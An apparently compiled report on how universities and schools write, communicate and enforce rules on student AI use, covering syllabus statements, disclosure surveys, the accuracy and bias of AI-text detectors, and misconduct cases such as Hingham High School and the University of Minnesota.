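A usable statement needs more than one of these sentences. *A Workshop Series for Effective Use of AI in Uncertain Times* (2026) describes a workshop in which physics instructors compared their department's syllabi. They found that the statements commonly set out the course's learning goals, the allowed and forbidden uses, and the consequences of a violation. The University of Kansas also suggests explaining the reason for the rule. If students know that a lab report is meant to teach them to interpret data, they can probably work out why the instructor lets a chatbot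 fix the grammar but not write the discussion.

The disclosure part needs to be just as specific. Tecnológico de Monterrey, in Mexico, tells students to "report and cite any use" of AI in academic work. ETH Zurich suggests citing the prompt as well. A student who has exchanged forty messages with a chatbot about one essay would struggle to follow that advice without knowing which prompts to cite.

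### Assessment scales and the Sydney model

A single statement for a whole course is often too general, because an instructor may want students to use AI for a project but not for a weekly exercise. An assessment scale lets the instructor choose a level of AI use for each piece of work. The lowest level usually bars AI, the middle levels allow it for tasks such as planning or editing, and the highest allows it throughout.

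The University of Queensland, in Australia, was an early example. Jin and colleagues report that it required educators to choose a specific level of AI use for their courses and declare it in the course profile. The Madrid university is defining course rules with three levels, in which AI is forbidden, allowed with disclosure or required for a given task.

Shared levels give students the same vocabulary in every course, but they don't make a restriction enforceable. An instructor can label a take-home essay "planning only" but can't tell whether a chatbot also wrote some of the text. One instructor interviewed for *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) accepted this, saying that in unsupervised work "students can use whatever tools they choose".

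The University of Sydney's rules divide assessments into supervised and open ones. Staff can exclude or limit AI in supervised assessments, such as exams, because they can see how students work. Students can generally use AI in open assessments, which they complete without supervision. The university relies on the supervised work to find out what each student can do alone.

The division is easier to enforce than a scale, and it spares honest students from competing with classmates who ignore a ban. It also limits the instructor's freedom. An instructor who needs to be sure that an essay was written without AI must have students write it in a supervised room, which takes staff time and suits a two-hour essay better than a month of research.

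Sydney's rules are unusually clear on paper. In July 2026 Poudyal collected the public documents of 20 Australian universities and applied them to 15 invented cases of student AI use. Sydney's binding rules settled all 15 without relying on an educator's discretion. Across all 20 universities, 68 per cent of the answers involved discretion.

### Five courses, five rules

A student might take history, programming, statistics, physics and a writing seminar in the same term. The history instructor might forbid AI, while the programming instructor allows it if students cite the model and the statistics instructor allows it only for two named assignments. The writing instructor might allow it for proofreading but not for drafting, and the physics syllabus might not mention it.

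Each of these rules may be right for its course. The programming instructor can prepare students for work in which AI writes much of the code, and the history instructor can require students to practise building an argument themselves. A campus-wide rule would either prevent one of them from doing this or be too vague to guide either.

When each instructor sets the rules, students have to remember which rule applies each time they open a chatbot and what they must disclose afterwards. Instructors interviewed for the programming study noticed this, and one said that different policies in every course caused "lots of confusion". Universities commonly advise students to ask before using AI. LaFrance points out that this advice favours students who know how the institution works and feel comfortable questioning an instructor.

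Physics is her least clear course, because the answer there depends on whether the university has a default. At William & Mary, she may not use AI if the course has no rule on it. Stanford treats AI in that case much like help from another person. Poudyal's comparison of two Australian universities, Curtin and RMIT, shows that some universities have no default. The binding rules at both didn't mention AI. Curtin's guidance said students needed written permission to use it, but RMIT's referred them to their course requirements without saying what applied if those didn't mention AI either. Poudyal could not find a supported answer in ten of the 15 cases at RMIT, compared with one at Curtin.

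University rules were especially unclear about outlines. Poudyal considered a student who used AI to outline an assignment and disclosed it, when the instructions did not mention AI. The rules at 11 of the 20 universities did not settle whether this was allowed. Four universities allowed it with conditions, four had rules that it might breach, and one clearly prohibited it. All 20 prohibited the same outline when the instructions banned AI.

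These classifications are less certain than they look. Poudyal did the main coding with help from an AI agent, and a second person, working without AI, agreed with only 57 per cent of a sample of 75 classifications. In ten of the disagreements, the second coder found conditional permission where Poudyal had found no answer, so the universities' rules may be somewhat clearer than the totals suggest. But if two careful readers disagree this often, students are unlikely to interpret the rules more consistently.

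Leaving the decision to instructors also fails when they don't make one. The physics workshop took place at a university that had decided not to issue a policy statement on AI. Some instructors there, unsure what AI use to allow, had given students no guidelines. Other instructors may write a rule but leave students to enforce it on themselves. *To Police or to Guide* (2026), a study of computer science instructors, found that they were shifting responsibility to students because AI use was hard to police.

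There is little evidence on whether the choice of rule affects learning. For *Does AI Policy Matter for Learning?*, Martingano collected syllabi from across the Universities of Wisconsin and surveyed the instructors. The policies varied widely, but students' mastery of the material appeared unrelated to them. If that result holds elsewhere, it weakens both the claim that instructors must have complete freedom to fit the rule to the course and the claim that a uniform rule would improve learning.

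The best argument for discretion is therefore that AI rules should depend on what a course is meant to teach, and that doesn't require every instructor to invent the wording or the default. LaFrance recommends that each campus set a common minimum for disclosure, attribution and students' responsibility for their work, and let instructors be stricter or more permissive. The physics instructors similarly wanted their department to offer a shared set of statements, ranging from no AI use to full use, and let each instructor choose among them.

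## How students and teachers read the rules

A rule on AI affects what students do only if they know it exists, understand what it means for their assignment and expect to be treated fairly when they follow it. Surveys from 2024 to 2026 suggest that many American schools had told their teachers and students very little about such rules.

### What schools told teachers and pupils

In December 2024 the EdWeek Research Center surveyed 990 teachers, principals and district administrators. Langreo (2025), in *Schools' AI Policies Are Still Not Clear to Teachers and Students*, reported that 60 per cent disagreed, completely or somewhat, that their district had made its AI policies clear to them. The same share disagreed that the policies were clear to students. The 60 per cent probably includes educators whose districts had no policy as well as those who found the policy confusing, because educators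 without a policy could reasonably have disagreed too. A technology coach in Virginia thought schools hesitated to write clear policies because they feared doing it "wrong" or setting a precedent they might have to revise.

The apparent progress since Education Week's figure of 79 per cent a year earlier may reflect a difference in the questions, because the older survey covered whether districts had a clear policy at all, not how well they had explained it.

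Gallup surveyed 2,069 public school teachers between 9 February and 2 March 2026 about the guidance they had received on ten tasks for which they might use AI. Ash and Senseman (2026) report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 18 per cent had received some formal guidance from school administrators, 48 per cent only informal guidance and 34 per cent none. Teachers with only informal guidance, such as a conversation with their principal, could still understand the rules well. The tasks were also the teachers' own, such as planning lessons and making assignments, so these figures don't measure how many teachers knew what their pupils were allowed to do with AI.

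The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, used a looser measure and found that 85 per cent of teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, and that about half had received some training or information from someone at their school, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). The research organisation RAND put use in 2025 much lower, at 53 per cent of core-subject teachers and 54 per cent of students, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026). Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) says RAND's results came from more than 16,000 students, parents, teachers, principals and district leaders. The two organisations probably defined use differently, and RAND's figure leaves out teachers of other subjects, but both found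 that training lagged behind use.

Researchers have surveyed pupils less often, and mostly about what their teachers told them. In a Common Sense Media survey that Mills Rodrigo cited in August 2026, seven in ten teenagers used AI for schoolwork, but only 44 per cent said they had received guidance on when to use it. Less than a third had discussed with a teacher what AI is and how it works.

A lack of guidance matters less where few people use AI. A California middle school principal told Langreo that not having a clear policy had caused no confusion, because only a couple of her teachers used AI often. But the share of teachers using AI at least a little rose from 34 per cent in December 2023 to 61 per cent in July 2025, according to Education Week. In 2026, 73 per cent of educators still said their district had no districtwide AI initiative (Education Week, 2026), though some of those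 districts may have had an AI policy without an initiative.

### What a careful reader could find out in Australia

University students usually have more rules to read, but reading them all may not settle the question. Poudyal tested this by applying the 15 hypothetical cases to the documents of 20 Australian universities. Twelve cases combined four kinds of AI help (an outline, rewritten language, one drafted paragraph and a major first draft) with full disclosure, no disclosure or a false declaration. The other three covered sources a student found with AI and then checked, references that AI had invented, and an outline for an assignment that banned AI.

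Poudyal checked each case against each university's binding rules and then its guidance, for a total of 300 combinations of case and university. The universities clearly prohibited the conduct in 120 of these and allowed it with conditions in 27. In another 97, a rule might have applied but its scope was ambiguous, and in 56 the documents supported no answer. A student would therefore have found a firm answer in 147 combinations, or 49 per cent. No university gave outright permission in any case, though Poudyal's strict test for that excluded any use that needed disclosure or an instructor's approval.

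The table shows how the 20 universities divided on some of the cases.

| What the student did | Allowed with conditions | Possible breach | Clearly prohibited | No supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI rewrite the language, and disclosed it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Kept one paragraph drafted by AI, and disclosed it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Kept one paragraph drafted by AI, without disclosing it | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
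| Used AI for a major first draft, and disclosed it | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Used AI for a major first draft, and denied it | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Found sources with AI and checked them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Included references that AI had invented | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 |

The universities disagreed most about cases where a student disclosed that AI had rewritten their work or written a paragraph of it. Some universities forbid AI unless someone has allowed it, so a student who uses it without permission has broken the rule even if they disclose it. Others allow it, within limits, if the student acknowledges it.

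At 14 of the 20 universities, the rules classified a rewrite or a single paragraph the same way whether or not the student disclosed the AI's help. Disclosure might still earn a lighter penalty, but Poudyal studied only how the rules classified the conduct.

The widest gap concerned students who asked a chatbot for sources and then checked them, which is an ordinary use. The documents from 16 universities contained nothing to support an answer for this case. Rules on authorship and editing cover text that ends up in the essay, but few deal in any detail with work that adds no text to it.

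Binding rules did not mention AI in 100 of the combinations. Guidance clarified 88 of those, so students who read only the formal policy would have missed many of the answers.

The 49 per cent figure is approximate. Poudyal and a second coder disagreed on 32 classifications, and 16 of those disagreements were about whether a rule clearly prohibited the conduct or only might prohibit it. Poudyal also chose the universities for variety, so they don't represent all of Australian higher education.

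### Nine rules at 101 American universities

In *Wording Matters* (2026), Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues at the University of Iowa studied both the rules and the people who read them. They collected 694 documents from 101 highly ranked American universities. Two researchers annotated 150 of them by hand and identified nine recurring rules. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then searched the whole collection for passages expressing these rules.

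| Rule | Universities, out of 101 | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Check with your instructor before using AI | 101 | 2,508 |
| You are accountable for inaccurate, biased or unethical AI content | 98 | 1,420 |
| Disclose work created wholly or partly with AI | 96 | 1,841 |
| All work you submit must be your own | 93 | 831 |
| Never share sensitive, personal or confidential information with AI | 92 | 1,344 |
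| Do not use AI to generate any content | 91 | 990 |
| Use AI only for specified purposes | 91 | 1,121 |
| Unacceptable use will have academic consequences | 87 | 827 |
| Passing off AI content as your own is academic dishonesty | 77 | 329 |

A researcher checked 320 of the passages and confirmed 331 of their 342 labels. Nobody measured how many passages the agents missed, so the true counts could be higher.

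The table counts 91 of the 101 universities as having a passage that forbids AI-generated content, but they did not all necessarily ban it. The collection included sample syllabus statements, so a university that only offered its instructors a ban as one option would count. Passages allowing AI for specified purposes also appeared at 91 universities, so at least 81 must have published both kinds.

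The median university had six relevant documents from four different sources, such as the provost's office, the teaching centre and individual faculties. Each office tended to write about its own work. Of the universities whose IT departments had published guidance, 97 per cent included a warning about confidential data in it. Of the academic integrity offices, 74 per cent mentioned penalties in their guidance. A student might have needed to find both offices' pages to learn what to type into a chatbot and what would happen after a mistake.

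### How wording affects openness

Mehreen and colleagues then interviewed 20 students and 20 instructors for 45 to 60 minutes each. They showed everyone the nine rules and asked them to pick three or four that seemed relevant, confusing, or hard to follow or enforce. Thirteen instructors and 12 students picked disclosure, the most common choice in both groups. Only two instructors and five students picked the rule on confidential data, although 92 universities had that rule.

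The team's main finding is that rules framed around misconduct can push students to hide their AI use, while rules about disclosure and responsibility encourage them to be open. Discussing the rule on passing off AI content, one student said, "I pretend not to use it", and expected instructors to think students who disclosed were "lazy" and give them lower marks. Another had heard so many warnings against AI that any use made them wonder, "is this gonna end up getting me in trouble?"

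That second student also remembered an instructor who encouraged AI use and asked only for correct citations. In that course, acknowledging a chatbot felt like ordinary practice. Students largely accepted the rule that made them responsible for errors in AI output, and several said they already checked it. One instructor liked the rule because students came to office hours to clear up misleading AI answers.

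The finding is plausible, but the interviews can't show whether students responded to a rule's wording or to what it allowed. The instructor who asked for citations had also permitted AI, and students have less to fear from admitting something their instructor permits. Students can also check a chatbot's facts without telling their instructor they used it, so the evidence that responsibility rules make students more open is weaker than the evidence on disclosure rules. A stronger test would be to give students the same permission in different words, assigned at random, and compare what they disclose.

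The samples were small, and each participant discussed only some of the rules. All the instructors already had AI policies for their courses, so the study leaves out those who had never written one. The students reported their own behavior, which nobody observed. The documents came from highly ranked universities, which may have more staff to write guidance than community colleges do.

Every university told students to check with their instructor, but one student said in an interview that they had decided not to ask. The student did not want to be "a tattletale", or to learn that AI was forbidden while everyone else was using it. An instructor thought the rule was reasonable in principle but impractical in a class of 200, where every request adds another exchange of messages. Universities that use this rule as their default therefore depend on a conversation that students and instructors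 both have reasons to avoid.

Bans had a different weakness, which was that some students ignored them. One student who used AI in a course that prohibited it did not feel dishonest, because none of the text was copied and "it was still all my own". Another had seen classmates ignore a complete ban and get better grades, and said students would not obey one.

### Five meanings of "your own work"

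The requirement to submit one's own work, which Mehreen and colleagues found at 93 universities, is common in Britain too. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) reports that students there understood it in at least five ways. Some thought the ideas had to be theirs, and others thought the writing did. Some applied the requirement only to the finished essay, not to the process of producing it. A student who supplied the ideas and had a chatbot write the sentences could follow the rule under one reading and break it under another.

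Wonkhe, a British publication on higher education, surveyed 1,055 students at 52 institutions through students' unions that subscribe to its service. It also ran focus groups with student representatives in February and March 2026. Representatives probably know university procedures better than most students, but they struggled too. One emailed her department about an assignment, and it referred her to the academic integrity lead. He also ran the module, and when she asked him, he told her to ask the academic integrity lead. She gave up on AI and stayed up all night to finish the work.

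Another student wanted to use AI to transcribe material essential to a dissertation. The supervisor did not know whether the rules allowed it, so the student left the transcription out and missed a distinction as a result. Wonkhe concludes that unclear rules harm the most conscientious students most. The cases support that, but they are individual accounts, and the survey did not measure how often caution lowered a grade.

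Some students, however, break the rules by using AI in ways they already consider unacceptable, and clearer wording would not tell them anything new. In a YouGov survey covered by Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students 'believe AI-assisted work will go undetected'*, between 41 and 58 per cent of students who had used AI to create graded work said their use was not acceptable, depending on what the use was.

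### Why students leave the declaration blank

The best-known figure on non-disclosure comes from a study by Chahna Gonsalves, who teaches marketing at King's Business School in London. Students there had to complete an AI declaration with their coursework. Kohli's *Disclosure or Disarray* reports that 74 per cent of the students who had used AI did not declare it, but *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) describes the same figure as the share of students who did not complete the form. The second group could include students who had not used AI and so were not hiding anything.

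Students who did use AI may leave the form blank for several reasons. Loughborough University points out that they may misunderstand the rules, forget the requirement or deliberately conceal something they should not have done. According to Mehreen and colleagues, the students in Gonsalves's study cited fear of consequences, ambiguous policies and inconsistent enforcement.

Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI*, asked 97 college students who used AI chatbots how often they disclosed it. Nine always did, nine never did and the rest fell in between. The 88 who did not always disclose gave these reasons:

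| Reason for not disclosing | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Others would judge them | 54% |
| They would be penalised | 44% |
| They wanted an advantage over other students | 39% |
| They felt it was cheating | 37% |

Of the 97 students, 52 said they were allowed to use AI in their academic work, and at least 43 of those 52 still sometimes kept quiet about using it. The survey ran from May to July 2024 and recruited through Slack channels, university mailing lists and personal contacts, so its percentages should not be applied to students in general. But it suggests that fear of other people's opinions can matter at least as much as fear of punishment.

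Later interviews fit that result. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) is based on interviews with 19 computing students, who overwhelmingly described hiding their AI use from classmates and instructors. Eight would discuss it only with certain people. The students felt guilty about hiding it, but the guilt did not lead them to disclose it. Instructors who try to shame students into honesty may therefore only make them feel guiltier.

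Students may also be more willing to disclose minor uses of AI than major ones. One student in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) would readily disclose using AI to check grammar or organise ideas, but would hesitate if it had contributed more to the writing. If that is common, disclosure forms will understate the help that instructors most want to know about. The study found that students were more willing to disclose when they felt safe doing so, and that perceived fairness and support from teachers made them feel safer.

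How consistently a course applies its AI rules may matter more to students' sense of fairness than how clearly the rules are worded. Wanqing Xia and Wei Wei surveyed 739 students on 25 courses in four rounds and found that students' views of consistency predicted whether they thought the process was fair more reliably than clarity did. Students who thought the process fair trusted it more, and trust was linked to disclosure, according to Student Voice AI's *Consistent GenAI governance is associated with student trust and disclosure* (2026). These are associations, and students who already trust their instructors may also judge them to be more consistent.

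### What a declaration is good for

Students in the Iowa interviews preferred to write a short disclosure rather than mark every AI-generated passage or hand in a whole chat history. Their instructors found short disclosures easy to read but sometimes useless. One said, "it's just not enough to say I use the tool", because an instructor also needs to know what the tool did.

Some universities ask students for more detail about their AI use. Hong Kong Metropolitan University requires them to list each tool and its purpose, and the University of Toronto asks for an appendix of prompts and outputs, according to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*. *Four common arguments acknowledging AI use and why they are wrong*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, objects that a long appendix takes time to read and may still not show whether the student thought about the answers.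 It argues that universities have to teach responsible use instead of inferring it from a transcript.

Declarations can also put honest students at a disadvantage. A languages student told Wonkhe that she avoided AI partly because declaring it "can affect how lecturers mark your assessment". Another student's university asked students to sign a statement that they had not used AI, after one tutor had encouraged them to use it as a guide. Wonkhe argues that such forms are "catching the wrong people", but it assumes, without showing, that the heaviest users are the least likely to declare honestly.

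Jeannie Marie Paterson, who directs a centre for AI ethics at the University of Melbourne, told Kohli that a disclosure should not be the only basis for punishing a student, because that would reward students who say nothing. Gonsalves wants universities to spend less effort on grading levels of disclosure and more on telling students what AI use each task allows. Mehreen and colleagues propose a standard form on which instructors state which activities are permitted, what students must disclose and how the rules will be enforced.

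Either proposal would have helped the student whose department sent her round in a circle, but would do little about someone who understands the rule and expects to get away with breaking it. Gonsalves told Kohli that universities have no real way to verify a declaration and that students have "no compelling incentive to be truthful".

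## How schools and universities detect and punish breaches

Few students report their own breaches, so a case usually starts when a teacher notices something odd in a student's work or a checking program flags it. The institution must then show that the student used AI and that the rule for that assignment forbade it. AI detectors have caused most of the public argument, but they can help prove only the first point.

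### From suspicion to appeal

Two American disputes that went to court left unusually full records of how an institution handles an accusation. One is the Hingham High School case. In the other, the University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics who appears to be the first student it expelled over AI, according to the Minnesota Daily.

The Hingham column below is based on Levenson. The Minnesota column combines an administrative judge's account (McKenzie's *Order of Dismissal*, 2025), a law firm's summary (LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, 2025) and a news report (Brown's *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, 2026).

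| Step | Hingham High School | University of Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Turnitin, a service that checks student writing, flagged parts of a history script in December 2023 | Graders thought exam answers from August 2024 did not match the student's earlier writing and used ideas from outside the course |
| Evidence | The revision history showed large pasted passages and about 52 minutes of work, against seven to nine hours for other students | ChatGPT gave near-identical examples and phrasing |
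| Student's reply | Met the teacher and the head of social studies, and admitted copying from Grammarly | Denied it in 35 pages, then had a hearing with an advocate and cross-examination |
| Who decided | The head of social studies | A five-member panel of faculty and students, unanimously |
| Standard of proof | None in the handbook's paragraph on cheating | More likely than not |
| Penalty | Zeros on two of the project's six parts, and a Saturday detention | Expulsion |
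| Appeal | No established route | To the provost's office, which upheld the expulsion in January 2025 |

"More likely than not" is the ordinary standard of proof in civil courts. American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. British universities generally use it too, and call it the balance of probabilities. It is much lower than the criminal standard. A panel that thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that a student cheated can find against them.

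The Hingham evidence was strong because the revision history recorded the pasting and the boy then admitted it. A similarity between a student's answers and ChatGPT's is harder to interpret. Standard exam questions tend to produce standard examples, so graders should also check how closely other students' answers resemble the chatbot's.

When a student admits a breach, the university doesn't have to argue over whether it happened. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 British universities and found growing reliance on declarations, admissions and vivas, which are oral examinations about the student's work. It also found fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. This is a concern because a nervous student may do badly in a viva, or may admit to something minor to end the matter.

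Most American states have published AI guidance, but few of the documents give schoolteachers concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating, according to *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026).

Unusually high scores can give a teacher good reason to suspect a whole class of cheating without showing which students cheated. *College Professor's Clever AI Trap Uncovers Rampant Cheating* (Stauffer, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, describes a Brown University class that averaged 96 on a midterm, with 40 perfect scores. In earlier years the average had been between 65 and 80.

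### What detectors can and can't tell

A modern detector is a model that a company trains on text by people and text by AI to separate the two by patterns in the wording. The detector gives a new essay a score, and any essay that scores above a chosen threshold counts as AI-written. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains that Pangram, a commercial detector, scores a document in segments before it produces an overall label.

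That study also compared Pangram with a rival, GPTZero, on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI and half as human. Their results differed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those Pangram flagged AI and GPTZero did not. Whether a student's work is flagged could therefore depend on which product the university bought.

Recent tests of AI detectors have found very few false alarms on text known to be written by people. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts, or 0.02 per cent. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false alarms from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, although with a sample that small, the true rate could still be about 1.5 per cent.

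University application essays are closer to coursework. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran both detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. False alarms were again rare when only the label "AI" counted as a detection, but much more common when "mixed" counted too. A university that opens a case over every "mixed" result is therefore using a much less reliable test than the one detector companies advertise.

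Detectors miss AI text far more often than they wrongly flag human text. The detector Pangram labelled between 26.5 and 45.2 per cent of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field. Its performance also varied strongly with the version of the AI model that rewrote the abstracts. Companies often release new models, so a detector's published error rate can soon be out of date.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested how AI detectors handle writing between purely human and purely AI. The University of Notre Dame team took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had an AI model both reword each abstract and write a new one from the article. The table shows how often the detectors flagged each kind of text.

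| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–25 abstracts that AI reworded | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from 2023–25 articles | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| AI versions from 2023–25 after processing by software that disguises AI text | 3.4% | 3.9% |

The flags on recent original abstracts may not be errors, since some of the researchers had probably used AI. However, the rate varied widely by field. Pangram flagged 26.6 per cent of recent theology abstracts and 2.1 per cent of recent chemistry abstracts.

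Rules on AI use are hard to enforce when AI has reworded a person's text. Pangram flagged most abstracts that people wrote and AI edited, and many universities allow some AI editing. A flag on such a text may therefore correctly detect AI without being evidence of a breach. Karr and colleagues conclude that students who use AI honestly for editing risk more than those who disguise AI text. That is true only where the rules allow as much editing as in the study, which told the AI model to improve the prose and not just correct its grammar. The study also used published abstracts, so its rates may not apply to first-year essays.

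### Why a small error rate can matter

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of honest essays that it flags. An accused student needs to know the share of flagged essays that are honest, which also depends on how many students break the rule.

These figures are illustrative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays break the rule and that the detector catches 80 per cent of those, or 80 essays. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it also flags nine of the 900 essays that follow the rule, so nine of the 89 flagged essays are false alarms. With a rate of 4 per cent, 36 of the 116 flagged essays are false alarms. The last two rows of the table show the results if only 20 essays break the rule.

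| Essays that break the rule, out of 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Guilty essays flagged | Innocent essays flagged | Innocent share of flagged essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 100 | 4% | 80 | 36 | 31% |
| 20 | 1% | 16 | about 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 4% | 16 | about 39 | 71% |

If a panel has to decide whether guilt is more likely than not, a flag alone would meet that standard for every flagged student in the second row, because 69 per cent of them are guilty. The university would then punish 36 innocent students along with the 80 guilty ones.

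If a detector flagged only 0.02 per cent of honest student essays, this problem would almost disappear, because a batch of 900 honest essays would produce a false alarm only about one time in six. The arithmetic is therefore a good argument against using weak detectors or acting on "mixed" labels, but a weaker one against the best products. Even a low rate adds up over a degree, however. A student who submits 40 honest essays to a detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

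### The dispute over non-native writers

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 Stanford paper, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61 per cent of these essays as AI-generated, but they classified essays by American eighth graders almost perfectly. Many early detectors flagged text whose words were easy to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable.

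A year later, researchers at the testing organisation ETS reached a different result. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), Jiang, Hao and colleagues trained their own detectors on essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found no bias against non-native speakers. These detectors were trained on the same kind of essay they were checking, an advantage that a university's detector seldom has.

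The Stanford figure should not be applied to detectors sold in 2026. Karr and colleagues found that long words and academic vocabulary went with higher scores, nearly the opposite of the pattern that got the TOEFL writers flagged. But they did not test groups of multilingual writers, so their study doesn't show whether newer detectors are biased against them. Students writing in a second language may also have more reason to use AI for translation or polishing. Even a detector with no bias against their English could then flag them more often than their classmates for help that the course allows.

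### Who switched detectors off

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, four months after the company launched it. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022 and calculated that the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them, even at the 1 per cent false-alarm rate the company claimed. It also objected that Turnitin did not explain how the detector worked. The Australian Catholic University stopped using the same product in March 2025.

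By October 2026, an AFP story in Digital Journal, *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026), described American universities in general as turning away from detectors. Many had kept paying for them, though. The California State University system spent over $1.1 million on Turnitin in 2025, including an extra $163,000 for AI detection, according to the news site CalMatters.

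Some British universities are leaving Turnitin altogether. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (Luckhurst, 2026) reported that Newcastle and Westminster would follow Southampton in letting their contracts end. Westminster described AI detectors as "probabilistic rather than conclusive" and thought Turnitin's plagiarism checker was largely ineffective against generative AI. It also wanted fewer submission systems, because students found it confusing to have several.

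Newcastle and Southampton objected instead to proposed contract terms on processing students' work with AI. Turnitin replied that it uses student work to train only a classifier that identifies likely AI text, not a generative model. So not all of these departures are about accuracy, and experts told Luckhurst that price mattered too. Newcastle and Westminster will both keep the service until summer 2027.

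American schoolteachers took up AI detectors quickly. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 68 per cent of teachers said they regularly used one in 2023–24. The organisation's later figure, for teachers of grades 6 to 12 in 2024–25, was just over 40 per cent, though the questions may not be comparable. In the 2023–24 survey, 64 per cent of teachers also said students at their school had got into trouble over real or alleged AI use, up from 48 per cent a year earlier. These figures count teachers who knew of a case, so they don't show how many students schools punished.

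### Counting cases

The best British figures come from freedom-of-information requests by the Guardian, which obtained data from 131 universities (Goodier 2025, *Revealed: Thousands of UK university students caught cheating using AI*). These universities proved almost 7,000 cases of AI cheating in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Partial figures for the next year pointed to a rate of about 7.5. More than a quarter of the universities did not yet record AI misuse as a separate category, so the true number of proven cases was higher.

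Proven cases are a poor measure of cheating. In a 2026 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 94 per cent of British students said they had used generative AI for assessed work. Much of that use was presumably within the rules, but the gap between reported use and proven cases is too wide for misconduct panels to be finding most breaches. Cases can also rise because staff are looking harder for them.

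The Australian Catholic University's experience shows how students can be harmed when staff search intensively for misconduct with an unreliable tool. ABC News reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them involving AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated, but confirmed that it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating. Some students had to hand over handwritten notes and internet search histories to defend themselves. One nursing student waited six months for a decision while applying for graduate jobs with results missing from her transcript.

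In effect, these students had to prove their innocence. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, expects the university to prove its case. Students can complain to the office after using up the university's own appeals. It considers whether the university followed its procedures and reached a reasonable decision, but doesn't mark the essay again. In July 2025 it published summaries of complaints about alleged AI use, including some it had upheld and some it had rejected.

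### What courts have required

American judges have required much less of schools than students and parents hoped. They generally defer to schools on grades unless a school has considered nonacademic factors, according to Walsh (2026) in *What Happens When Parents Take Schools to Court Over Their Kids' Grades*.

In the Hingham case, Levenson found the handbook sufficient even though it did not mention AI. He assumed that a mark on the boy's reputation deserved the same protection as a suspension of up to ten days. On that assumption, *Goss v. Lopez*, a 1975 Supreme Court decision, required the school to tell the boy what it accused him of and on what basis, and to let him give his side. A few meetings over two days were enough, and the school did not have to provide an appeal.

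The parents also needed to show that the school's conduct "shocks the conscience", an extremely high standard. Levenson saw no wrongdoing by the school at all. He rejected the arguments that cheating requires proof of intent and that nobody can plagiarise a machine because it is not an author. The family's lawyer questioned the accuracy of the detection tools, but Levenson did not have to rule on that because the boy had admitted using AI.

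A harsher penalty probably requires a more specific rule. Levenson cited a 1970 decision in which another Massachusetts judge suggested that a severe punishment without a specific rule might sometimes be unconstitutional. That judge would have considered whether the student already knew the conduct was wrong. A school whose handbook doesn't mention AI therefore takes little legal risk in giving a detention for wholesale copying, but would take more in expelling a student for asking a chatbot for an outline.

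The boy finished the course with a C-plus. His teacher calculated that without the zeros he would have had a B-minus. He scored a 5, the top score, on the national exam in the subject, according to Route Fifty's *Judge rebuffs family’s bid to change grade in AI cheating case* (2024). Nobody disputed that he knew the history. Levenson's preliminary ruling of November 2024 did not decide the school's motion to dismiss the case, and no later ruling has been widely reported.

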